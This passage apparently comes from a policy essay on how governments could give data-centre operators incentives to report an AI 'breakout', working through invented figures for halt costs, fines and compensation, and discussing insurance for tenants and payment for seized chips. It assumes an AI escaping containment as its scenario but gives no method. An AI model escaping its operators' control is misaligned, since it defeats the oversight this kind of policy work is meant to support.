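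Suppose that an operator that reports a breakout has to halt, at a cost of $1.2 billion. An operator that stays silent has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered, in which case it faces the same halt and a fine. If the operator cared only about money, the fine would have to exceed $2.8 billion to make reporting cheaper than silence. If the state paid $0.4 billion to operators that reported promptly, a fine of about $1.5 billion would be enough. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why some compensation can be worth paying even to an operator that was at fault.

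Payment for a halt should depend on conduct. An operator that had switched off its isolation system should receive nothing, while one that had followed every rule and met a danger nobody had foreseen has a much better case for sharing the cost with the public. Tenants who were training harmless models in another hall did nothing wrong. The government could pay them itself or make the operator insure them as a condition of its licence. The insurance requirement would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the accident.

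If the state seized the chips and kept them after the danger had passed, it should pay for them even if the operator had been careless, though the carelessness might justify a fine or a smaller award.
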